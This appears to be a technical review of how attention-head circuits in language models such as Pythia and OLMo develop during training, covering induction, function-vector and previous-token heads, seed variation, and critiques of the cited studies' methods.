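| Step | Heads that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
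| Name movers and copy suppression, acting on the prediction | Those scoring above 10% on a test of copying or suppression | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition, acting on the name movers | Those whose positional signal raises the logit difference and draws the name movers from "John" to "Mary" | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads, acting on S-inhibition | Those with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score | Generally above 50% |

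They computed the scores for models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. For the 160M model they used every checkpoint after all the types of head had appeared, and for the larger models about a third of the checkpoints. The scores stayed fairly level, and none shifted sharply when heads changed function. This is good evidence that, once the circuit exists, known types of head continue to account for most of what it does.

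A steady score is weaker evidence that the model keeps solving the task in the same way, because the score for the last step pools two types of head that use different methods. Name movers make "Mary" more likely, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely. Suppose name movers account for 60% of the effect at one checkpoint and copy suppression for 10%, and at a later checkpoint the shares are reversed. The score is 70% both times, although the model has gone from mostly copying the right name to mostly suppressing the wrong one. The calculation also uses absolute effects, so a head that pushes towards the wrong name adds as much to the score as one that pushes equally hard towards the right name. Plotting the two types separately, with their signs, would be a much better test.

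The researchers acknowledge that their cutoffs "can be arbitrary" and argue that applying the same ones at every checkpoint keeps the comparison fair. This is stronger support for the flat trend than for the level of the scores. An above-average induction score is an easy cutoff to pass, and the more heads pass it, the larger the share of the effect they will account for, whatever they do. We need to know what the same number of randomly chosen heads would score before treating 50% as high.

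### A third of the heads in common

Xu listed the induction heads at ten checkpoints or fewer in each of three models and compared the first list with the last. The measure is Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = number of heads on both lists / number of heads on at least one list

The overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. In Xu's counts for Pythia 1B, five heads had a selectivity of at least 50 (the cutoff used in the previous section) at about 6 billion tokens, and three did at the end of training. Two heads are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33.

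OLMo 1B also has an overlap of 0.33, but for a different reason. Its heads joined and none left, so a single early head became three, and 1/3 is 0.33. The overlap therefore can't distinguish replacement from growth. The share of early heads that survive does so easily: two out of five in Pythia, and one out of one in OLMo. (Xu's text puts OLMo's first circuit at 10 billion tokens, but two of the final heads had passed the cutoff by then, which would make the overlap 0.67. The published figure matches the checkpoint at 2 billion tokens.)

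In OLMoE the overlap is 0.29. The two most selective heads at 20 billion tokens were well above the cutoff, with scores of 165 and 156, but fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. By contrast, no head in any of the three models stopped being an attention sink after becoming one.

Xu varied the cutoff from 30 to 100, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. The finding that the lists differ is therefore fairly robust, but "a third" is only approximate. The lists are so short that one head can change the overlap considerably. In Pythia 1B, head (5,7) was almost the strongest at 6 billion tokens and ended up close to the cutoff. Counting it in the final circuit would raise the overlap from 0.33 to 0.50.

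The circuit's size also depends on the cutoff. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed all heads above various cutoffs from the fully trained Pythia 1B and measured how often the model still completed a repeated pair of random tokens.

| Selectivity cutoff | Heads removed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 4.05% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 11 | 0% |

Three heads account for most of the effect, but the others contribute too. In OLMo 1B, removing the two heads with a selectivity above 100 produced all the measurable effect, and also removing (12,8), which appeared later, made no further difference. If a circuit consists of the heads whose removal matters, OLMo 1B had its whole induction circuit by 10 billion tokens and kept it, which would make the overlap 1. But the test isn't very sensitive. OLMo 1B completed only 20 of the 2,000 test sequences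 correctly before any heads were removed, and one after the first two were removed, so removing a third could hardly lower the score further.

Overlap between whole circuits has a similar weakness. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* also compares each checkpoint's full set of circuit components with earlier sets and with the final one. The circuits drift towards their final form as components swap in and out, and larger models appear more stable. But larger models also have larger circuits, and one swap changes a large set less, so some of the extra stability is due to circuit size alone. Replacing one component out of 5 lowers the overlap to 4/6, or 0.67, whereas replacing one out of 50 lowers it to 49/51, or 0.96.

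A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights kept the same five induction heads when its training text changed from one collection of English web pages to another. Xu takes this as a sign that the circuit is robust to a change of data, but the extra training covered only about half a billion tokens of similar text. The heads in Pythia 1B had nearly 300 billion tokens of training in which to change.

### Do the departed heads still matter?

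A head can lose the attention pattern of an induction head and still contribute to induction. To check for this, Xu ablated the heads that had dropped off the list and, for comparison, random heads from the same layers. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | What they had become | When the circuit formed | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
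| OLMoE, all departed heads | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, (10,2) alone | Attention sink | not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, (6,1) alone | Duplicate-token head | not reported | −3.1 |

The heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered. Head (6,1) in OLMoE had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token. The model still relied on it, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, most of the final 4.8%. Removing (3,15), which was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint and never an induction head, lowered accuracy by about as much. Changes in the list of induction heads therefore overstate how much the working circuit changed, at least in OLMoE.

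Xu explains this by treating the search for an earlier occurrence as one step of induction. The standard mechanism, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head, has no such step, so it is still unclear what these duplicate-token heads contribute.

Pythia 1B gets only about 81 of the 2,000 sequences (4%) right at the end of training, which leaves little room to measure a drop. When Xu removed eleven random heads from the same layers as that model's induction heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 36%, depending on which heads were removed. Xu allows for this variation by comparing each result with four to eight random removals, but the contrast between the two outcomes for heads within OLMoE still comes mainly from one head of each kind in one training run.

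### Before the circuit works

All the path-patching scores come from checkpoints at which the John and Mary circuit already existed. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026, Findings of EMNLP) studied the period just before it formed. For a while, Pythia models prefer the wrong name. Choosing at random would give 50% accuracy, but the 160M model scores 31.7% at step 2,000, the 410M model 29.3% at the same step, and the 1B model 36.3% at step 1,000. All three later come close to 100%.

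The dip doesn't show up in the overall loss. On a fixed sample of the Pile, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The mistake was also small in absolute terms. At its lowest point, the model gave "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary" about 1.2%, and on nearly 99% of the prompts its first choice was some other word. The dip recurred in nine other 160M runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. All nine fell below 50%, with an average low of 27.7%.

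Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to copying that develops before suppression. They found that 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model pushed it towards the repeated name. On new prompts, they replaced the output of these heads with its average over prompts in which no name is repeated, and the logit difference rose by 0.80. When they changed the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads' contribution followed the new name, so these heads do copy names.

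They then took (8,9), the head that does most to suppress the repeated name in the finished 160M model, and traced it backwards.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the score of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Copying the finished weights of this one head into the model from step 2,000 raised accuracy to 68.7% and the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value. In the 410M and 1B models, the same operation covered 68% and 40% of the distance, respectively. The missing suppression therefore explains a good part of the failure. Other things must also change during training, because the finished 160M model still gets 78% of the prompts right without (8,9).

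The information at the second "John" even goes from hurting performance to helping it. Replacing the activations there with random noise raised the logit difference by 0.92 at step 2,000 but lowered it by 4.13 at the end of training. Someone who assumed that the circuit at step 2,000 was a weaker version of the finished one would get the direction of this effect wrong.

This doesn't contradict the stable path-patching scores, because those begin later. The two studies fit together quite well, since head (4,6) became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens, where the 160M model's accuracy is lowest on the released grid. It would be worth checking whether (4,6) is one of the 21 harmful heads.

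The released checkpoints show the dip but are too sparse to show its shape clearly. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) therefore retrained the 160M model on the deduplicated Pile and published a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000, in *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. The new run's accuracy is lowest at step 2,850, or 5.98 billion tokens. This timing is specific to the new run, because the released model was already starting to recover at step 3,000. The two runs' losses differ by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards.

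After step 3,000 the new checkpoints are 200 steps apart, so the run shows the fall in more detail than the recovery. The copying heads also have a smaller effect in this run, where replacing their output raised the logit difference by only 0.18. On a stricter measure, where the right name must also gain on an unrelated third name, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

The evidence from models outside Pythia is more limited. Two GPT-2 models showed the same order of events with different suppressing heads. An early checkpoint of OLMo 1B had an accuracy of 43.7%, and replacing the activations at the second mention increased its logit difference by 0.04. At the end of training, the same replacement reduced the logit difference by 5.14.

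Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the training text may favour copying early on. The order of the text is unlikely to be the reason, since the three runs with a new data order also dipped.

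## Are induction heads what makes few-shot learning work?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, because some of them match similar items as well as copy repeated names. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that met the definition of an induction head could also handle a small classification puzzle. Each line of text followed one of four templates and ended with that template's label. At the end of "January bird", the head attended mostly to the label after "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and little to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across a range of such puzzles, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

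"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small models with only attention layers, but "medium, correlational" in large ones. It also warns that the evidence is stronger for the point in training when the heads form than for the end of training, because a model could later switch to another mechanism without changing its in-context learning score.

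### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two abilities. One is few-shot learning, usually measured by accuracy, in which the prompt shows the model a task through examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the model should answer "late". The other is predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, which the 2022 study's score measures as a fall in loss. Olsson and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but conceded that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) calls it the token-loss difference, to distinguish it from few-shot learning.

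The two can easily diverge, because ordinary text often repeats itself but contains few lists of worked examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of the tokens in its sample of the Pile complete a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. A head that copies can lower the loss on many of these, but it can't produce "late" in the antonym prompt, because the word never appears there.

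### Heads that carry the task

A function-vector head, or FV head, is one whose output carries the task that the examples demonstrate. Its score measures how far that output can restore the task in a prompt whose examples make no sense. Yin and Steinhardt computed it with a method from Todd and colleagues (2024):

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and average the head's output.
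2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt reads "hot: short, tall: cold, early:".
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once as it is and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.

FV score = output for the right answer with the replacement − output for the right answer without it

They averaged this over many tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. As a check, they added together the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts, a third of the way through the model's layers. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most models, with the exception of Pythia 2.8B.

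### Removing one kind and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models: seven deduplicated Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by FV score as FV heads. That is about 20 heads of each kind in Pythia 6.9B, but only one of each in the 70M model. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%.

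The scores are still correlated. In most models, the FV heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads rank about as high for FV, so removing many induction heads also removes some FV heads. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1% to 20% of heads that ranked highest on one score, but kept any that were in the top 2% on the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used for scoring.

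| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top FV heads | Above 1B, falls about as much as when random heads are removed | Above 345M, falls more than when FV heads are removed |
| FV heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially, and the gap from the row above widens with model size | Above 345M, falls less than in the row above, but the gap narrows with model size |

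Without the sparing rule, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. Earlier studies had therefore probably attributed to induction heads an effect that came from heads that do both jobs. In the 70M model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations on three new 3B models and found the same split between the two measures. They also plotted how much each ablation raised the loss at each position in a text. Removing FV heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then mostly levelled off, whereas the increase from removing induction heads grew with position. This helps explain why the token-loss difference is so insensitive to FV heads, because equal increases at the 50th and 500th tokens cancel out.

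Yin and Steinhardt's comparison isn't entirely even, because they chose FV heads for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for where they attend in random text. Heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are likely to matter more for others, whatever their mechanism. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) partly answer this objection in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, because they chose copying heads by effect as well, measuring how much each one raised the probability of the next token in a repeated random string. When they removed the top copying heads from Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate a list of words. OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly. The results for Pythia 6.9B were less clear, which is unfortunate because the developmental evidence comes from Pythia.

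### When each kind appears

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction and FV scores for the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each. In every model, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and FV heads at about step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while FV scores rose gradually until the end of training.

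Induction heads probably do appear before FV heads, but the date for FV heads is imprecise. Only eight of the 154 available checkpoints were scored, and a gradual rise has no obvious starting point. The paper describes FV heads as appearing "substantially later" than induction heads in its text, but "slightly later" in the caption under the curves. The FV score also depends on what the rest of the model can do. If an early checkpoint can hardly name an antonym even with good examples, restoring the task will hardly raise the probability of the right answer, so a head could carry the task for some time before its score rose. Scoring the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would narrow the date, but the score would still depend on the rest of the model.

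Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before the FV scores rose. This timing is some evidence against the view that FV heads make few-shot learning work. Yin and Steinhardt allow that induction heads may contribute to the first improvement and FV heads to the later ones.

Part of the early rise may be plain copying. In 13 of their 45 tasks, the answer is in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the first word of a list. In others, there are so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. Şahin and colleagues measured this effect in a 1B model that they trained with Pythia's settings. When sorting news stories into four topics, the model scored 32.7% with ordinary prompts but 0.3% when none of the examples had the right answer. This is a harsh test, because a model that copies any label from the examples must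 be wrong. In two further runs with other seeds, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. But when the examples left out the right answer, average accuracy on tasks that can't be solved by copying stayed below 3% until step 3,000. So in these models, at least, the ability to do a new task from examples came noticeably later than the ability to copy.

### Heads that change from one kind to the other

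Many of the final FV heads in Pythia began as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of the heads that stayed induction heads, but these scores then fell as their FV scores rose. None of the final induction heads had a high FV score earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain this.

The first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. The model would learn the simpler mechanism first and build the better one from it, after which the simpler one would fade in those heads. This fits the direction of the change. It also fits the later appearance of FV heads and their position in slightly deeper layers, both of which are expected of a more complex computation. But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, which the conjecture doesn't explain.

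The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. The heads that seem to change role would be doing both jobs, and their induction scores would fall only because their attention is spread over more things. This explains why induction and FV scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt think it fits badly with their ablations, in which removing FV heads without high induction scores still did a lot of harm.

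It may fit better than they suggest, because the test spares only the top 2% of induction heads. A head at the 90th percentile for induction still counts as a "pure" FV head.

The one-way pattern is also weaker evidence for the first conjecture than it looks. Induction heads form early in these models and FV scores rise late, so a head was unlikely to be an FV head first. And a head's change of role doesn't show that the first role was needed for the second. Copying may be the easiest useful thing for a head in the middle layers to learn, and the same head might have become an FV head without learning to copy first. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to test this.

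### Training without a reward for copying

That experiment is harder than it sounds, because training seems to produce some way of copying as long as copying helps predict the text. In a 160M model, Şahin and colleagues reset the weights of every head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, and the model ended up with about three times as many high-scoring heads as usual. When they penalised the attention pattern instead, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position.

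So they trained two 1B models on the Pile with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out of the loss every token that completed a pair seen earlier in the context. In "Vera Lund opened the letter. Then Vera Lund", that model still reads the second "Lund" but isn't trained to predict it. They tested both models on 34 tasks that require them to generate their own answers, with five examples per prompt.

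| | Ordinary training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that reach a prefix-matching score above 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Repeating random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| 34 tasks, ordinary prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 34 tasks, right answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Choosing the first of three listed words | 94.9% | 19.1% |

The model with few induction heads did about as well as the ordinary model on the 34 tasks, began to improve at a similar time, and still formed FV heads that mattered for its answers. But its token-loss difference got worse over training, so by the 2022 measure it was not learning from context at all. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. It repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000, so the effect on copying comes from which tokens they left out.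 At 2.8B parameters, the model without the reward scored 25.2% on the 34 tasks with ordinary prompts, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model of the same size.

This is good evidence against the strong form of the first conjecture, in which a model needs the usual burst of induction heads before it can learn tasks from examples. In the earlier experiment on syntax, by contrast, suppressing the attention heads did delay the grammatical ability. The model without the reward did better when the examples lacked the right answer, but any label copied from such examples is wrong, so this result doesn't show that copying is a handicap.

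A weaker form of the conjecture could still be true, since some induction remained and a few heads may be enough to start from. Şahin and colleagues also trained a stricter version that treated similar tokens as identical and left out 52.5% of the text. That model copied even less, but its accuracy on the 34 tasks with ordinary prompts fell to 10.9%. They plausibly attribute the drop to the loss of other useful training signal, but they ran no control that left out the same amount of text at random. The runs also stop at step 19,900, soon after FV heads emerged in the public Pythia models and long before those heads reached full strength. Since the new checkpoints are public, someone could trace each FV head back and see whether it went through a weak induction stage.

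### Other architectures and OLMo

Kapl and colleagues trained three models that get their depth in different ways: an ordinary 36-layer model, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of them, and one that ran a single block of layers twice. FV heads emerged later than induction heads, and removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads in all three models. But removing larger numbers of induction heads, while keeping the top FV heads, hurt few-shot accuracy more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much few-shot learning relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how developers build the model.

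The OLMo evidence concerns a related kind of head, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads. These copy a whole word or its meaning, while ordinary induction heads copy one token. In OLMo 2 7B, some of the strongest concept heads first scored highly as token copiers, much like the heads that changed role in Pythia. The pattern was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. Concept heads and FV heads have different functions. When Feucht and colleagues moved the output of concept heads from one translation prompt to another in Llama 2 7B, the model produced a different word in the same language. Moving the output of FV heads instead made it express the original word in a different language.

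*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of the 7B model on a small labelling task. When labels recurred in the prompt, both models predicted a label at every checkpoint. Removing sixteen duplicate-token heads from the 1B model reversed that preference even at the first checkpoint, 21 billion tokens into training. Much later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the 1B model stopped predicting a label when none had recurred, though the 7B model mostly avoided this by 42 billion. These figures are rough because there were only thirty prompts of each kind, and the first checkpoint is too late to show how the earlier behaviour formed. Pythia 1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so its results can't show whether the two behaviours develop in the same order.

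## Do the findings hold for other seeds and model families?

Most of the Pythia dates given so far come from one training run per model size, all on the same text in the same order. Such a date could be due to the architecture, those particular batches or luck, and we can't tell which by checking whether the sizes agree. Runs with other seeds can rule out some of these explanations, and models from other families can rule out more.

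### Forty-five more Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), making ten per size with the original. The new runs use the standard Pile and Pythia's usual settings and checkpoint schedule, and they add about 7,000 checkpoints to the suite.

A new seed changes the starting weights and the order of the training text. The training software shuffles whole documents before joining them and cutting the result into sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents are next to each other. It probably also changes which tenth of the Pile the run never reaches. The corpus, tokenizer, tokens per step and learning-rate schedule stay the same. An event that happens at the same step in all ten runs therefore can't depend on one unusual batch or one unusual set of starting weights, but it could still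 depend on any of the shared settings.

Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks. On four of them, every model scored about as well as random guessing, so the evidence comes from the other four. Accuracy was similar across seeds of the same model size, except for two 410M runs, and it improved most after about step 1,000. At every size except 410M, it fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These step numbers are approximate because the benchmark runs skip every checkpoint between steps 3,000 and 13,000.

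Similar accuracy can hide a lot of disagreement about individual questions. To measure this, the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for answers that match by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between each seed and the original run, measured by κ, was about 0.7 near step 1,000 and about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end. If questions have four options and chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give different answers to 37.5% of the questions, even though their scores are nearly equal. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak may be an artefact.

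They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Across seven such tasks, the probes' scores started to rise at around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The curves for different model sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the measure. These correlations are weak evidence that the timing matches across sizes, because curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate highly even if one rises noticeably later.

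Some of the timing that the fifty runs share may come from their common learning-rate schedule rather than from anything about language or transformers. The learning rate warms up until about step 2,000 and then declines. The angle between the probes at consecutive checkpoints, which shows how much the representations have changed, was also largest at about step 2,000 and then shrank. Runs with a longer warm-up would test whether the schedule affects the timing.

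Van der Wal and colleagues note that the change near step 1,000 coincides with the published timing of induction head formation, but they did not score attention heads. They also see a problem with using their runs to connect the two changes. If both happen at the same time in every run, no run shows what happens to one when the other comes late. Consistency across seeds therefore supports the timing of the change but does not reduce the uncertainty about its cause.

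### Two runs that went wrong

Seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model had spikes in loss and drops in benchmark scores. They were the only runs whose final scores were more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size.

To look for differences in the weights, van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of its weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns every checkpoint to one of five states and estimates how a run moves between them. Stable runs went through the states one after another, while the two faulty runs jumped back to earlier ones. The table gives the average training step at which each transition happened, with the variation between seeds in brackets. The 410M row leaves out the two faulty runs.

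| Size | First transition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 (±700) | 38,000 (±3,500) | 72,000 (±2,200) | 108,000 (±2,700) |
| 31M | 7,000 (±700) | 42,000 (±2,600) | 69,000 (±2,100) | 104,000 (±2,000) |
| 70M | 6,000 (±600) | 28,000 (±3,100) | 58,000 (±3,300) | 94,000 (±2,500) |
| 160M | 2,000 (±0) | 18,000 (±800) | 61,000 (±1,500) | 100,000 (±1,600) |
| 410M | 18,000 (±22,600) | 35,000 (±24,100) | 73,000 (±20,900) | 114,000 (±4,900) |

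In the paper's text, the second and third transitions fall between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which doesn't match these figures. It is also unclear whether the transitions are abrupt changes. A five-state hidden Markov model will divide even a smooth drift in the weights into five stretches, and the divisions will tend to fall in similar places if the runs drift at similar speeds. The 410M runs vary a great deal even without the two failures, and nobody has explained why.

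The faulty runs moved into the third state too early, well before their scores fell, but this is of little use as an early warning so far. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a 410M run's final score from its states. With the whole run, their regression explained 99% of the variation in scores, but it had only ten runs to fit, and seed 4 dominates them. The regression's values are −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for the rest. They add up to zero, so they look like predicted scores in standard deviations. Seed 3 therefore seems to have ended much closer to the stable runs than to seed 4.

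Two failures in ten runs is a lot, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%. None of the forty new and original runs at the smaller sizes failed by this measure. Above 410M, each corpus has only one current run per size. If the 1.4B model develops differently from the models closest to it in size, outsiders can't tell whether this is due to its size or an unusual run.

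### Separating starting weights from data order

The 45 runs can't show whether starting weights or data order matters more, because each seed changes both. EleutherAI has also published some 160M models that vary only one of the two, although Pythia Paths, the personal page on Pythia's releases, applies the same conclusion to all the public seed runs. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, three runs change only the data order compared with the original model, and three change only the starting weights. The card gives the original model's seed as 1234, so "seed 0" is only a label.

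A researcher could use these runs by finding when an event occurs in each of the six and comparing how much the timing varies within each group. If the timing varies among the runs with new data orders but hardly at all among those with new starting weights, data order has more influence on it. With three runs in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, and a result at 160M might not apply to larger models. The dip in performance on the John and Mary task, described earlier, recurred in runs of both kinds, so neither the original data order nor the original starting weights are necessary for it.

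### The wrong seed 0

For a long time, the seed 0 models for the two smallest sizes, EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M*, were the wrong ones. According to corrections on their model cards, the models at both addresses before 27 February 2026 were trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI has since moved them to new names ending in "deduped" and replaced them with models trained on the standard Pile.

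The nine new seeds at each size all use the standard Pile. Pythia Paths checked the archived evaluations behind *PolyPythias* and traced the 14M and 31M results for seed 0 to files that now belong to the deduplicated models. At these sizes, the published comparisons between seed 0 and the other seeds therefore involve a difference in training data as well as in seed.

The agreement scores are the most likely to be affected, because every comparison includes seed 0. At 14M and 31M, all nine values of κ compare a model trained on one corpus with a model trained on the other. Training on different text probably makes two models agree less often, so the true agreement between seeds may be somewhat higher than the published figure. The accuracy curves should hardly change, since they show the median of ten runs and only one is wrong. The training maps for 14M and 31M also include one wrong run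 each.

Results at 70M, 160M and 410M don't depend on the two mislabelled models, except where van der Wal and colleagues used the small models' training maps to predict how 410M runs would end. The two faulty 410M runs are faulty regardless of the mislabelling. Rerunning the agreement scores with the corrected models would take little compute at these sizes. Alternatively, using seed 1 as the reference would avoid the old files.

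Any other study that loaded "pythia-14m" or "pythia-31m" before the correction has the same problem. The documentation can still mislead readers. An indexed copy of the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* says the 14M model has no version trained on the standard Pile, although one now exists under the original name.

### Previous-token heads in different runs

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the new seeds to study a specific component. The study looks at previous-token heads, the ones that supply induction heads with information about the preceding word, in nine seeds each of the 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M models. Each head's score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token just before:

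score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence, and a(i, i − 1) is the attention from position i to the one before it. A head that always attended to the preceding token would score 1. Trott computed the score on sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

The curves for different seeds of the same size were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.99, and the average correlation between sizes was 0.95. In most models, the score began to climb at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all the models.

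The sixteen checkpoints limit how precise this agreement can be. Twelve of them come from the first 1,000 steps, and at most one lies between step 1,000 and step 50,000. Trott's curve puts the start of the rise between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range. The rise could therefore start several hundred steps apart in two seeds and still look the same.

Larger models had an earlier rise, a steeper slope and a higher peak. Part of the difference in peak height may come from following only each model's best head. The 14M model has 24 heads and the 410M model has 384, so the larger one has many more chances to contain a very specialised head. Comparing the average of each model's top 5% of heads would reduce this advantage. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found no detectable effect of model size on when the rise began, so a size effect on one kind of head can't be assumed for another.

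The location of the heads varied more across seeds. There is no reason to expect a head to have the same number in two runs, because swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. Comparing layers is fairer, but the layer varied too. In the 14M models, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across all the models, later layers attended less to the preceding token on average.

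Trott measured only where heads attend and didn't remove any, so the best-scoring head may matter a lot in one seed and little in another. This is worth checking because, in the earlier OLMoE finding, the model still relied far more on one of the two heads that had left the induction list than on the other.

### From single words to longer phrases

Several studies of small models describe learning as a fixed sequence. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* trained its own small transformer, which first learned bigram probabilities, or how likely a word is given the one before it (such as how often "Lund" follows "Vera"). The model then learned longer n-gram probabilities, which take the previous n − 1 words into account, before forming previous-token heads and finally induction heads. Michaelov and colleagues cite two further studies in which heads that copy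 from the context appeared only after the model had learned the n-grams of its training text.

The last part of this sequence is almost inevitable, because in the standard mechanism an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head and can't work before one exists. Pythia's released checkpoints hardly test this order, since both kinds of head appear between the same few checkpoints. The equation from Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of induction at about step 400, a little before the range in which Trott's previous-token scores start to rise. If the standard mechanism is right, that can't be the real order, so the two measures must be detecting different stages of the heads' development.

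The early part of the sequence is easier to test on public models because it concerns predictions rather than attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues tested it on the Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters, the extra Pythia seeds, and two sizes of GPT-2 with four seeds each. They also trained eighteen small models on the same English web pages, with six seeds for each of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV architectures. Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward and have no attention heads of the usual kind. For a given seed, all three architectures trained on the same sequences at the same steps, with the same tokenizer.

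Michaelov and colleagues count 1,418 model instances. They presumably did not use every checkpoint of the eighteen new models, because those models have 1,314 checkpoints, which would leave only 104 for about sixty public runs. At each checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability the model gave to each of about 78,000 words in sentences absent from the training text. They then compared these values with n-gram log-probabilities from the training corpus.

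In every model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by bigrams and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer n-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. Larger models moved further away from short n-grams than smaller ones did.

Because common words also tend to appear in common phrases, a second analysis estimated separate weights for three influences:

log-probability of a word = b₀ + b₁ × (unigram) + b₂ × (5-gram) + b₃ × (similarity to the context)

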